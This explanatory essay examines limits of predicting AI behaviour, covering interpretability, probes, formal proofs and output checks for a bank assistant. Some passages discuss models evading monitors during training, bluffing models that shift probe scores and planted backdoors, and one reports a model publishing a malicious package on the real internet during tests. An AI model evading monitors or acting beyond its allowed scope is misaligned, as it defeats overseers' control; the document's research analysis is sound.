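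A common objection is that training a model against a monitor teaches it to evade the monitor. If the reward depends on a pattern of internal activity, the model can learn to change the pattern and keep the behaviour. The monitor then stops detecting the behaviour, and the engineer still hasn't fixed it.

Goodfire addresses this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Training changes the student's weights but not the copy's, so the student can influence the score only through the text it writes. To cheat, it would have to find false corrections that register as true in the original model, and the legibility grades are meant to keep it from writing strange text that merely triggers the probe. Prasad and colleagues hoped that learning to correct errors would be easier than cheating, and their results suggest it was. The reported gains are based on Gemini's verdicts rather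 than the probes' scores, and the reward probes also worked about equally well on the trained model's own activity.

Prasad and colleagues partly acknowledge the limits of that evidence. The training lasted 360 steps, and they say further optimisation might favour evasion. They also used much the same Gemini setup to create the labels and to judge the results, so Gemini's consistent errors could go unnoticed unless their manual checks caught them. In the podcast, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam agree that such methods are immature and probably should not yet be used on the most advanced models.

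*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a related test of how long a probe remains valid. Its experiments used reinforcement learning that taught models to bluff on questions whose answers could not be derived. A probe fitted to the original model still separated the two kinds of question in ten of these bluffing models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted. A positive score was supposed to mean "derivable", and even the underivable questions now averaged between 2 and 13, compared with 22 to 27 for the derivable ones. With its old cut-off, the probe would have passed many of the bluffs. An engineer would have to recalibrate it after each round of training. (The reward there did not depend on the probe, so the models had no particular reason to fool it.)

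### Named concepts inside the model

Goodfire takes readings from an ordinary model, while the company Guide Labs changes the design so that part of the computation is readable from the start. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. To train it, the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then used those concepts to label over a trillion tokens of text.

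A layer near the end of the network splits the internal state into known concepts, which training ties to the labels, unknown concepts, which the model develops for itself, and a residual for what is left. The final step from there to the logits is a weighted sum, so the logit of a token $y$ splits exactly into contributions:

$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\,(e_k \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(f_j \cdot W_y) + r \cdot W_y.$$

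Here $c_k$ and $u_j$ measure how active each known and unknown concept is, $e_k$ and $f_j$ are the directions that represent them, $r$ is the residual and $W_y$ is the set of weights for token $y$. Suppose the logit for "Yes" is 2, with 1.2 from a known concept of permission, 0.5 from unknown concepts and 0.3 from the residual. Switching off the permission concept lowers the logit to 0.8. If the logit for "No" stays at 1, "No" becomes the top-scored token, and an engineer can work this out without running the model again.

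The sum is exact however much each part contributes, so its exactness doesn't show how much of an answer people can read. It would still be exact if nearly all of the answer passed through unknown concepts. Guide Labs reports that as it trained larger models, more of each prediction passed through concepts rather than the residual, and the known concepts became better separated from the unknown ones. The first trend alone doesn't establish that known concepts carry most of the answer, because the increase could be in unknown concepts.

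The design also explains only the last step. A large network still computes which concepts become active, much like any other language model. If a customer asks about an estate and the "early withdrawal" concept fails to activate, the equation shows that the concept was missing but not why, and the bank could not have used it to predict the failure.

The concept layer seems to add modest overhead. It accounts for 4% of the parameters, and would fall below 1% in the largest models if built the same way. In experiments across three orders of magnitude of computation, the loss of efficiency stayed small and did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's benchmark results were within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

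### Reading individual neurons

Explanations of ordinary models leave out much more. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the difficulty was that single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In one image model, a neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack several concepts into the same neurons to save space, and they turned to learned features like those in Anthropic's graphs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this conclusion was mostly mistaken. In Cammarata's view, the neuron detects V-shaped contours, which appear in both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Other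 neurons branch out as they learn. For example, one started with the letters "iy" and expanded to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how much weak activity the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

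In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi notes that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's team had found interpretable at OpenAI in 2023, although some coverage compared the two. The older figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. Since that model has not changed, better tools and a different standard of judgement account for most of the rise from 1.7% to 90%.

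*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, tests whether descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Half of this task is easy because the comparison passages were random text, which seldom resembles what a neuron responds to.

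A second, harder test relies on the fact that switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong activity with values that a model had guessed from the neuron's description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also use the descriptions to write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These are predictions about new inputs, but only about one neuron at a time.

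In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the prompt concerns either of two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact.

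Even with a good description of every neuron, an engineer would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Tigges and colleagues found that dropping the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model raised its loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at a time. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, enough to form about 41 billion pairs.

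The reply also found that Goodfire's figure left out a part of the network that is always on. When inneratom-ai counted that part, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% under a more efficient way of choosing them.

### Proofs from mechanisms

In very small models, researchers have turned a mechanism into a guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, known as compact proofs. A program $V$ takes the model's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, and returns a number that is certain not to exceed the model's accuracy on a given distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$:

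$$V(\theta, E) \;\le\; \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,M_\theta(x) \text{ is correct}\,].$$

A good explanation makes this number higher and the proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the idea on one-layer models that find the largest of several numbers. Suppose such a model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Checking every possible input takes 16.8 million runs. But the model might work by giving each number an attention score that rises with its size and then copying the number that gets the most attention. In that case, a proof can compare the scores of all 2,016 pairs of different numbers. If the larger number always leads by at least 5, and the four numbers differ, the largest receives at least

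$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-5}} \approx 98\%$$

of the attention. The proof then needs to show only that the copying step works despite the other 2%, and the result covers every such input.

Real weights do not follow the explanation perfectly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use, so it has to cover the case where they all push in the worst direction. A hundred deviations of up to 0.1 could then shift a logit by 10, although if their signs were random the typical shift would be about 1. The 2024 paper identifies the accumulation of such errors as a key obstacle and suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. These estimates would make larger models easier to handle but give up the guarantee.

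*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work extended the method to models that do clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 is 2) and related algebraic operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. People still write these proofs by hand, which keeps the method from being used on larger models. The paper therefore explores a procedure that would derive a proof from automatically extracted features.

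*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms for image models that find a small circuit and prove that it agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all slight changes in brightness to one photograph. Text has no obvious equivalent to such a region, because adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer.

A proof also needs an exact definition of a correct output, such as "the largest number". The bank could define the correct charge for a given withdrawal exactly, but defining every acceptable sentence about that charge would be much harder.

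### How far interpretability can go

Optimists expect progress to accelerate. Cammarata argues that networks have no second way of learning that scrambles unrelated concepts, so scientists can study them directly. With modern tools, this works better than most people expect, and each neuron researchers understand limits the possible explanations of its neighbours. Larger models also tend to have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Cammarata speculates that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

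Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what engineers could do if this work succeeds. They could weaken the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, find out exactly why it did something strange, and monitor its internal activity for signs of trouble while people use it. A model with a million neurons is far too large for people to label by hand, but AI agents can now do much of the labour, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, so there is more reason for optimism.

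Sceptics accept many of the findings but doubt that they are enough to predict a model's outputs. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and he doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could help carry out a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and nobody could tell this from the two neurons' descriptions.

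An engineer can explain why the assistant gave one customer the wrong charge by finding the parts that caused it. Showing that the assistant will never make that error requires a more complete explanation, because the engineer has to rule out every other way it could happen. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% of poles is 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles, and a rare failure might depend on only a few of them. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their own methods would be only modest evidence that it is safe, because they could easily have missed one.

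Some researchers doubt that better tools will close the gap. Chris Olah of Anthropic, a founder of the field, has said that much of what happens in neural networks may be unobservable "dark matter". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in a 2024 talk quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* that, for fundamental reasons, he does not believe people will ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. He hopes instead to build systems that reach their answers through interpretable parts.

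Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field shares a problem of method with neuroscience. Researchers can now observe a great deal inside a network, but they lack agreed rules for inferring a mechanism from what they observe, so local findings do not readily build on one another. If they are right, even a complete catalogue of neurons would leave the most important work, inferring the mechanisms, still to be done.

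### Behaviour foreseen from the inside

Researchers have predicted behaviour from a model's internals before seeing it, but mostly in narrow cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, an early example, maps the internal activity of an image classifier. The map for frying pans and woks showed that the network treated noodles as evidence of a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture then fooled the network 45% of the time, and other attacks designed from the maps succeeded up to 93% of the time. A tester without the map would have had little reason to try noodles. The map showed the direction of the effect but not which pictures would change.

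Internal activity can also reveal an output shortly before it appears. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude write a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. A monitor could use such a signal to stop a bad answer before the customer reads it, but the signal exists only after the customer has sent the request.

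Other forecasts come earlier but are less specific, like the distances between prompts and training examples that Li and colleagues measured before fine-tuning.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closest to what the bank's engineer wants. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to build methods that find hidden behaviours from the weights. Some of the test models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find what fine-tuning had added. But researchers had planted these behaviours deliberately, and the auditor had the original model for comparison. A fault already in the original would not show up as a difference between the two.

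## Arguments that full predictability is impossible

Better tools may close many of the gaps in testing and interpretability, but some researchers argue that certain gaps can never be closed. They cite the theory of computation, the way small differences grow, and the difficulty of foreseeing what a more intelligent system will do.

### Undecidability

This argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties that are non-trivial, meaning that some computable functions have them and others lack them.

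1. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property.
2. "Answers every request acceptably" is a non-trivial property.
3. A model that can run code and store notes without limit can carry out any program.
4. So no procedure can decide, for every such model, whether it will answer every request acceptably.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short proof of the first premise, which adapts easily to the bank. Suppose someone had a checker that was always right. For any program, they could build an assistant that runs the program to the end, discards the result and only then answers customers, always correctly. This assistant would answer every request acceptably if the program stops, but would never answer anyone if it runs forever. The checker's verdict would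 therefore reveal whether the program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They give a more direct example, a model that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on its own code, and misbehaves if the checker approves it.

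No company would deploy either of these systems. The theorem applies to a checker that must return a correct yes or no for every program, including programs designed to defeat it. A checker that may also return "can't tell" avoids the contradiction, and it would be useful if it rarely gave that answer for the systems that companies build.

The third premise is also false of a plain language model. The model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and the software stops it after a set number of tokens, so it always halts. Its input also has a maximum length, and Melo and colleagues point out that a checker could therefore in principle try all $2^L$ inputs of $L$ bits, which makes the question decidable. The question remains intractable, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{517}$ different prompts of 100 tokens.

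A proof can cover every input without running them all, as the compact proof for models that find the largest of four numbers does. Melo and colleagues recommend designing systems so that a proof is possible, by combining parts that already have the desired property. In their simplest example, a judge program inspects each output, and the system replaces any output that the judge rejects with a standard one that it accepts. This guarantees that every final output passes the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that checks for the desired property correctly.

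One argument is that agents reintroduce undecidability, because an outer loop may call the model any number of times. Limiting the number of steps restores decidability. But a step limit does not make an agent that searches the web predictable, because its output depends on pages that nobody has written yet.

Fox (2024) disputes how far Rice's theorem reaches. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a reply to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

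### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model must sometimes be wrong. They use a diagonal construction, a technique Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

1. Every language model is a computable function from prompts to answers.
2. A program can list all the models in a broad class, which includes every existing one, and all possible prompts.
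3. For any such list, there is a computable "truth" that disagrees with each model on at least one prompt.
4. So every model in the class hallucinates.

The table shows the construction for three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 1 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| "Truth" | No | Yes | No |

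The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so it differs from Model 0 on Prompt 0, from Model 1 on Prompt 1, and so on down a list of any length. Xu and colleagues give each stage of a model's training its own row, so further training doesn't help. If the answers can be any text, the correct answer to each prompt can differ from the answers of every model with the same or a lower number. Model 20 is then wrong on Prompt 20 and every later prompt. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to questions with several right answers by counting everything as correct except the model's most probable output.

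The conclusion does not follow from the third premise. The bottom row is "true" only because the construction makes it so, and a different list of models would produce a different truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that the proof has to assume a truth defined outside the set of models. The bank's rule about early withdrawal does not depend on any model's answers, and a one-line program can state it correctly every time. The theorem shows that every model would be wrong under some possible truth, without showing that every model is wrong about the actual world.

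Xu and colleagues apply their result to real models by saying that their formal world is part of the real one. Their list of ordinary problems that take too long to compute is better evidence. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 letters that use only A and B, and the number doubles with each extra letter. A model whose running time grows more slowly than that must fail to list them all once the strings are long enough, though it could still decline the task. Xu and colleagues accept that a model may say "I don't know" any number of times, and that a model that never answers does not hallucinate. They also say that the theorem does not cover models that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, such as from a database.

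A guarantee of infinitely many errors also says nothing about how often they occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this reply. Suppose half of all users send Prompt 0, a quarter send Prompt 1, an eighth send Prompt 2, and so on. Model 20 is wrong on every prompt from number 20 onwards, but together those prompts make up less than one request in a million. (The bound that Kalai, Vempala and colleagues prove does concern frequency, but it has a statistical basis.)

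Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any set of correct answers and any fixed distribution of prompts, enough correct training data can push the chance of error below any chosen level. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty string for anything else. The program needs an impractical amount of data: by their formula, more than five million billion examples for questions of up to ten characters in a 27-character alphabet. They use it only to show that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate, so the errors people meet in practice must come from the data or the training method.

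The proof assumes a fixed distribution of prompts, so it offers no protection against an attacker who seeks out the remaining errors.

### Small differences that grow

The next argument starts from how text generation works.

1. A tiny change in the input, or in how a computer rounds its sums, can change one token of an answer.
2. Every later token depends on that one, so the two texts grow apart.
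3. Nobody can know all these tiny changes in advance.
4. So nobody can predict what a long answer will say.

Physicists describe such behaviour as chaos. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows roughly as

$$|\delta_t| \approx |\delta_0|\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 per step, a difference of one ten-millionth exceeds 1 after 33 steps. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, report signs of chaos in language models. They made small random changes to the vectors that represent a prompt and followed the model's internal states as it wrote. The states moved apart within a bounded region, as chaos theory would lead one to expect, but they did so in intermittent jumps.

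One would expect jumps if choosing a token usually erases small differences between runs, since runs that pick the same token continue from the same text. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) states that both runs must choose the top token if it leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ and no logit differs between the runs by more than $\varepsilon$.

The danger therefore lies mostly at near ties. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found that most microscopic changes to a prompt's vectors had no effect on the model's final internal state, while a few caused sudden jumps. They then adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied, and tried a fine grid of further changes. Neighbouring points on the grid had different top tokens about 16% of the time.

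*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) measured how common such ties are. It tested speculative decoding, in which a method that takes little compute drafts several tokens and the model checks them in one pass, with slightly different rounding from ordinary generation. Of 2,700 answers of 100 tokens each, 94% still matched the ordinary version exactly. Where the others diverged, the top two logits were at most 0.023 apart, and only 1.1% of all positions had a gap that small. Longer answers are more likely to contain a tie. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested a similar checking method in the coarser BF16 format and found that 32% of answers had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128.

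The first two premises are therefore sound for long answers, but the conclusion is about what an answer means, and different words can mean the same thing. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats. On a set of programming problems, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of the problems, but its two programs either both passed the tests or both failed for 97.6%. The model solved about half the problems, so the agreement does not come from failing everything. Agreement was lower in school mathematics, where changing the format switched 19% of the same model's answers from right to wrong or the reverse.

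A near tie between "Queens" and "New York City" is harmless, but one between "Yes" and "No" can reverse the bank's advice. Engineers can often find harmful ties beforehand by sampling the answer several times, which shows the model's probability split between two meanings. Long reasoning is harder to check this way because a harmless-looking word choice near the start may lead to a different conclusion hundreds of tokens later. Engineers can also remove the rounding differences, but customers will still type different things.

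Clear-cut chaos does occur in a different kind of system. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed models a probability-weighted average of all possible next tokens instead of one chosen token, which preserved small differences that choosing a token can erase. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeated itself or became chaotic. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped requests altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

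Jones notes that ordinary generation is a different system from the loop studied, although some newer reasoning methods do feed continuous values back into the model. Some of the loop's behavior was still predictable. Jones used the mathematics of chaos to forecast how long the loop would stay near a repeating pattern that had just disappeared, and was right to within one iteration in 42 of 48 cases.

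### The "AI Uncertainty Principle"

Liu, McIntosh and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Chaotic Semantic States of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a limit modelled on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum physics:

$$\Delta S \cdot \Delta O \;\ge\; \frac{\hbar_{\mathrm{AI}}}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the uncertainty of the model's internal "semantic state" before it receives the prompt, and $\Delta O$ is the variability of its output. If this were a theorem, reducing the uncertainty of the internal state below a certain point would force the outputs to vary more.

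Liu and colleagues' inequality is an analogy to Heisenberg's. Heisenberg's follows from the mathematics of quantum theory, but Liu and colleagues do not derive theirs from the mathematics of language models. They estimate $\hbar_{\mathrm{AI}}$ from data by choosing the value that brings $\hbar_{\mathrm{AI}}/2$ closest to the measured products in the least-squares sense. This makes $\hbar_{\mathrm{AI}}/2$ the average of the products, not their minimum. If the products were 1, 2 and 3, the supposed lower limit would be 2, and the first product would violate it.

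The experiments don't show a trade-off either. Specific prompts, such as "Describe the Eiffel Tower" instead of "Describe a place", lowered the average entropy of the outputs from 8.74 to 8.09. Liu and colleagues think the output varied less because the internal state was less uncertain, which would mean both quantities fell together. They acknowledge that the principle borrows only its form from physics, and that it fails when software restricts outputs to a fixed format, because variability can then drop almost to zero. Their measurements are more useful for deciding how to write prompts. Adding clauses made the answers steadier up to about the third clause and less steady after that.

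### Steering a model to any meaning

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) examines which meanings a person can get a model to express by choosing the prompt. It defines a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences, much as the map $\Phi$ does, and counts a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet. It argues that a well-trained model has at least a small probability of expressing any meaning, and that under further conditions the right prompts can make it express a chosen meaning almost certainly. The paper calls this controllability.

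The stronger claim depends on a postulate that the model's map between meanings is effectively one-to-one and covers every meaning. Soatto and colleagues call this the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say it cannot yet be tested. The postulate seems doubtful for the bank's assistant, which might give the same reply, "Please contact your branch", to a customer who has lost a card and to one whose husband has died.

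Even if the postulate holds, controllability is almost the opposite of unpredictability, because someone who can reliably steer a model to a chosen meaning must know how it will respond to the prompts they use. The result casts doubt on guarantees that cover every prompt. The bank could not promise that the bare model will never say withdrawals are free, because a determined customer might find a prompt that makes it say so. Soatto and colleagues add that designers can build in safeguards that act before the model reaches an unwanted meaning.

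### Foreseeing a cleverer system

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people could not foresee events after the creation of an intelligence greater than their own. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later turned a similar thought into a proof by contradiction, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A system cleverer than its observers will sometimes give answers that they could not have found.
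2. Anyone who can predict an answer exactly can also give that answer.
3. So observers who could predict all the system's answers would be at least as clever as the system.
4. They are not, so they cannot predict them all.

The argument is sound for exact answers, at least if the observers work unaided. If the system's output is deterministic, a person with a copy can predict its answers by running the copy, but they are using the system's own ability to get the answer early.

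People usually need to predict something less than the exact answer. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong engine's moves, since otherwise she could play them herself. She can still foresee that she will lose. Under the Elo system, which chess uses for ratings, a player who is $d$ points stronger has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. For a lead of 800 points, that is 99%. She can also be sure that every move will be legal. That forecast has nothing to do with the engine's skill, because the program considers only legal moves.

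Melo and colleagues remark that establishing a property of one computer takes a much bigger computer, which would make it hopeless for people to oversee systems more powerful than their own. This is a fair description of trying every case, but checking a particular answer is often far easier than finding it. Few people can quickly find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. Proof checkers do the same for mathematical proofs. An observer can therefore know in advance that every answer that passes such a check will be correct, without knowing what the answers will be.

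Knowing that a system will succeed is less useful when the means matter as well as the result. The chess player does not know whether the engine will sacrifice its queen, and has no reason to care. In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic could expect Claude Mythos 5 to pursue its target persistently, but did not foresee that the model would publish a malicious package on the real internet to reach it. The more capable a system is, the more routes it can find to a goal, and knowing that it will reach the goal is little help in predicting which route it will take.

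### What the arguments rule out

These arguments rule out stronger forms of predictability, but the bank could still have an assistant that states the right charge to nearly everyone who asks.

| Argument | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | A checker that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program | A proof about one assistant that engineers designed with the proof in mind |
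| Diagonal construction | A model that would answer every question correctly whatever the truth was | An assistant that is right about the bank's charges and declines what it doesn't know |
| Sensitivity | A word-for-word forecast of a long answer by someone who lacks the exact prompt or cannot control the arithmetic | A forecast that the answer will mention the 1% charge, if sampling shows no split between meanings |
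| Controllability, if the postulate holds | A promise that a model without safeguards will never express a certain meaning | A forecast of its response to a given prompt |
| Foresight | Exact knowledge of all a cleverer system's answers without running it | Knowledge that its answers will have a property which a program enforces |

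## Placing fixed rules and checks around a model

The bank can let the model's text vary while ordinary software controls what reaches the customer, just as a chess program allows its engine only legal moves. The software can restrict the form of the output, do the calculations, check the finished answer, and withhold it if it fails the check.

### Restricting the form of the output

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to follow a schema written by the engineer, which lists the fields the output must contain and the kind of value each may hold. The bank's schema might require a true-or-false field `allowed` and a numeric field `charge_percent`.

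*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) compares two tools that enforce a schema. Outlines turns it into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a position in the format and determines which tokens may come next. XGrammar compiles a grammar into a bitmask, a row of ones and zeros that marks every token as permitted or forbidden. Either way, the software removes the forbidden tokens before each choice and rescales the rest:

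$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in A,$$

where $A$ is the set of permitted tokens. Every finished output therefore fits the schema.

An output that follows the schema may still be wrong. One with `allowed` set to false and `charge_percent` set to 0 has the right form, but it wrongly states that the customer's money is locked. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of enforcing a schema on BFCL, a benchmark in which a model has to call the right function with the right arguments. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already wrote every call in a valid format, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

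Removing tokens can make answers worse. Suppose the schema permits only "Yes" or "No". Without that restriction, the model would write "No problem, you can withdraw for a 1% charge" 57% of the time, a plain "Yes" 40% of the time and a plain "No" 3% of the time. "No" would therefore make up only 7% of the answers that already fit the schema. But the software checks only one token at a time. It lets the model write "No", then blocks "problem" and ends the answer, so 60% of customers read that they can't withdraw. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, who found that simple constrained decoding distorts a model's output towards valid but worse answers.

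Large schemas cause further problems. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from documents, found that providers' constrained modes support only part of the schema language and sometimes lower accuracy. For US company filings, whose schema had 369 fields, no output was valid. Constrained decoding also makes a model fill in every field, including difficult ones it could skip if it wrote freely. The bank's engineer should therefore let `allowed` take a third value, "cannot determine", so that the model doesn't have to choose true or false when the bank's terms leave the question open.

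### Handing the rule to a program

The bank can also take the rule away from the model. The model then only reads the request and writes a call that gives the deposit, the amount $a$ and the withdrawal date $d$. An ordinary program looks up the date $m$ on which the term ends and computes

$$\text{charge} = \begin{cases} \min(0.01\,a,\ £500) & \text{if } d < m \\ £0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

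The formula returns £500 every time for a withdrawal of £80,000 before the end of the term. Anyone can read the cap in the formula without searching a network's internal activity. The formula also defines "early".

The program cannot check whether the call describes what the customer wants. If she asks about £10,000 and the model enters 1,000, the program returns £10, which is correct for the amount entered, and she expects to pay £90 less than she will owe. The model may also skip the call and answer from memory, or misquote the result.

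Better design closes some of these gaps. The software can offer the model only the logged-in customer's deposits. It can also put the result into a fixed sentence that repeats the inputs, such as "Withdrawing £1,000 from deposit 4417 on 18 December will cost £10." The model then can't misquote the figure, and a customer who asked about £10,000 may notice the mistake.

### Checking the answer and declining to give it

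Some replies need free text, which software can check once the model has written it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. As AWS describes it, a policy consists of variables, each with a name, a type and a description, and logical rules that connect them. The bank's rule might be

$$\text{days\_to\_end} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{charge} = \min(0.01 \times \text{amount},\ 500).$$

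Suppose the assistant writes, "You can take out your £10,000 next week, a month before the term ends, free of charge." A language model translates this into an amount of 10,000, a positive number of days left in the term and a charge of 0. The rule requires a charge of 100, so the statement contradicts the policy. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service also explains why an answer is right or wrong, and the assistant could use that explanation to correct its answer.

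The logic is exact, but language models translate the written policy and each answer into it. *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification* describes a safeguard in which the service translates several times and checks whether the results are logically equivalent. The paper reports soundness above 99%. Several translations can still share the same misreading, just as repeated samples can share the same wrong answer.

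The table compares the three methods on five errors.

| Error | Schema | Charge program | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes "ten thousand" where the format needs a number. | Prevents it | No help | No help |
| The model works out 1% of £10,000 as £10. | No help | Prevents it | Catches it |
| The reply adds that withdrawals are free in December. | No help | No help | Catches it, if the translation is right |
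| The model enters £1,000 when the customer asked about £10,000. | No help | No help | No help |
| The bank's staff put the wrong rate into the rules. | No help | No help | No help |

When an answer fails a check, the software can ask the model again and eventually fall back on a fixed reply, such as "Please contact your branch". Suppose 73% of the model's answers are right and its attempts are independent.

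| Arrangement | Right answer | Wrong answer | Referred to a branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Perfect check, one attempt | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| Perfect check, up to three attempts | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Check that misses one wrong answer in ten, one attempt | 73% | 2.7% | 24.3% |
| The same check, up to three attempts | 95% | 3.5% | 1.4% |

With the imperfect check, retrying gives far more customers the right answer, but it also creates more chances for a wrong answer to pass. If the model gets a particular request wrong every time, retrying only makes it more likely that the customer receives a wrong answer.

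### A proof that nobody could predict

In mathematics, a check can cover everything that matters. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

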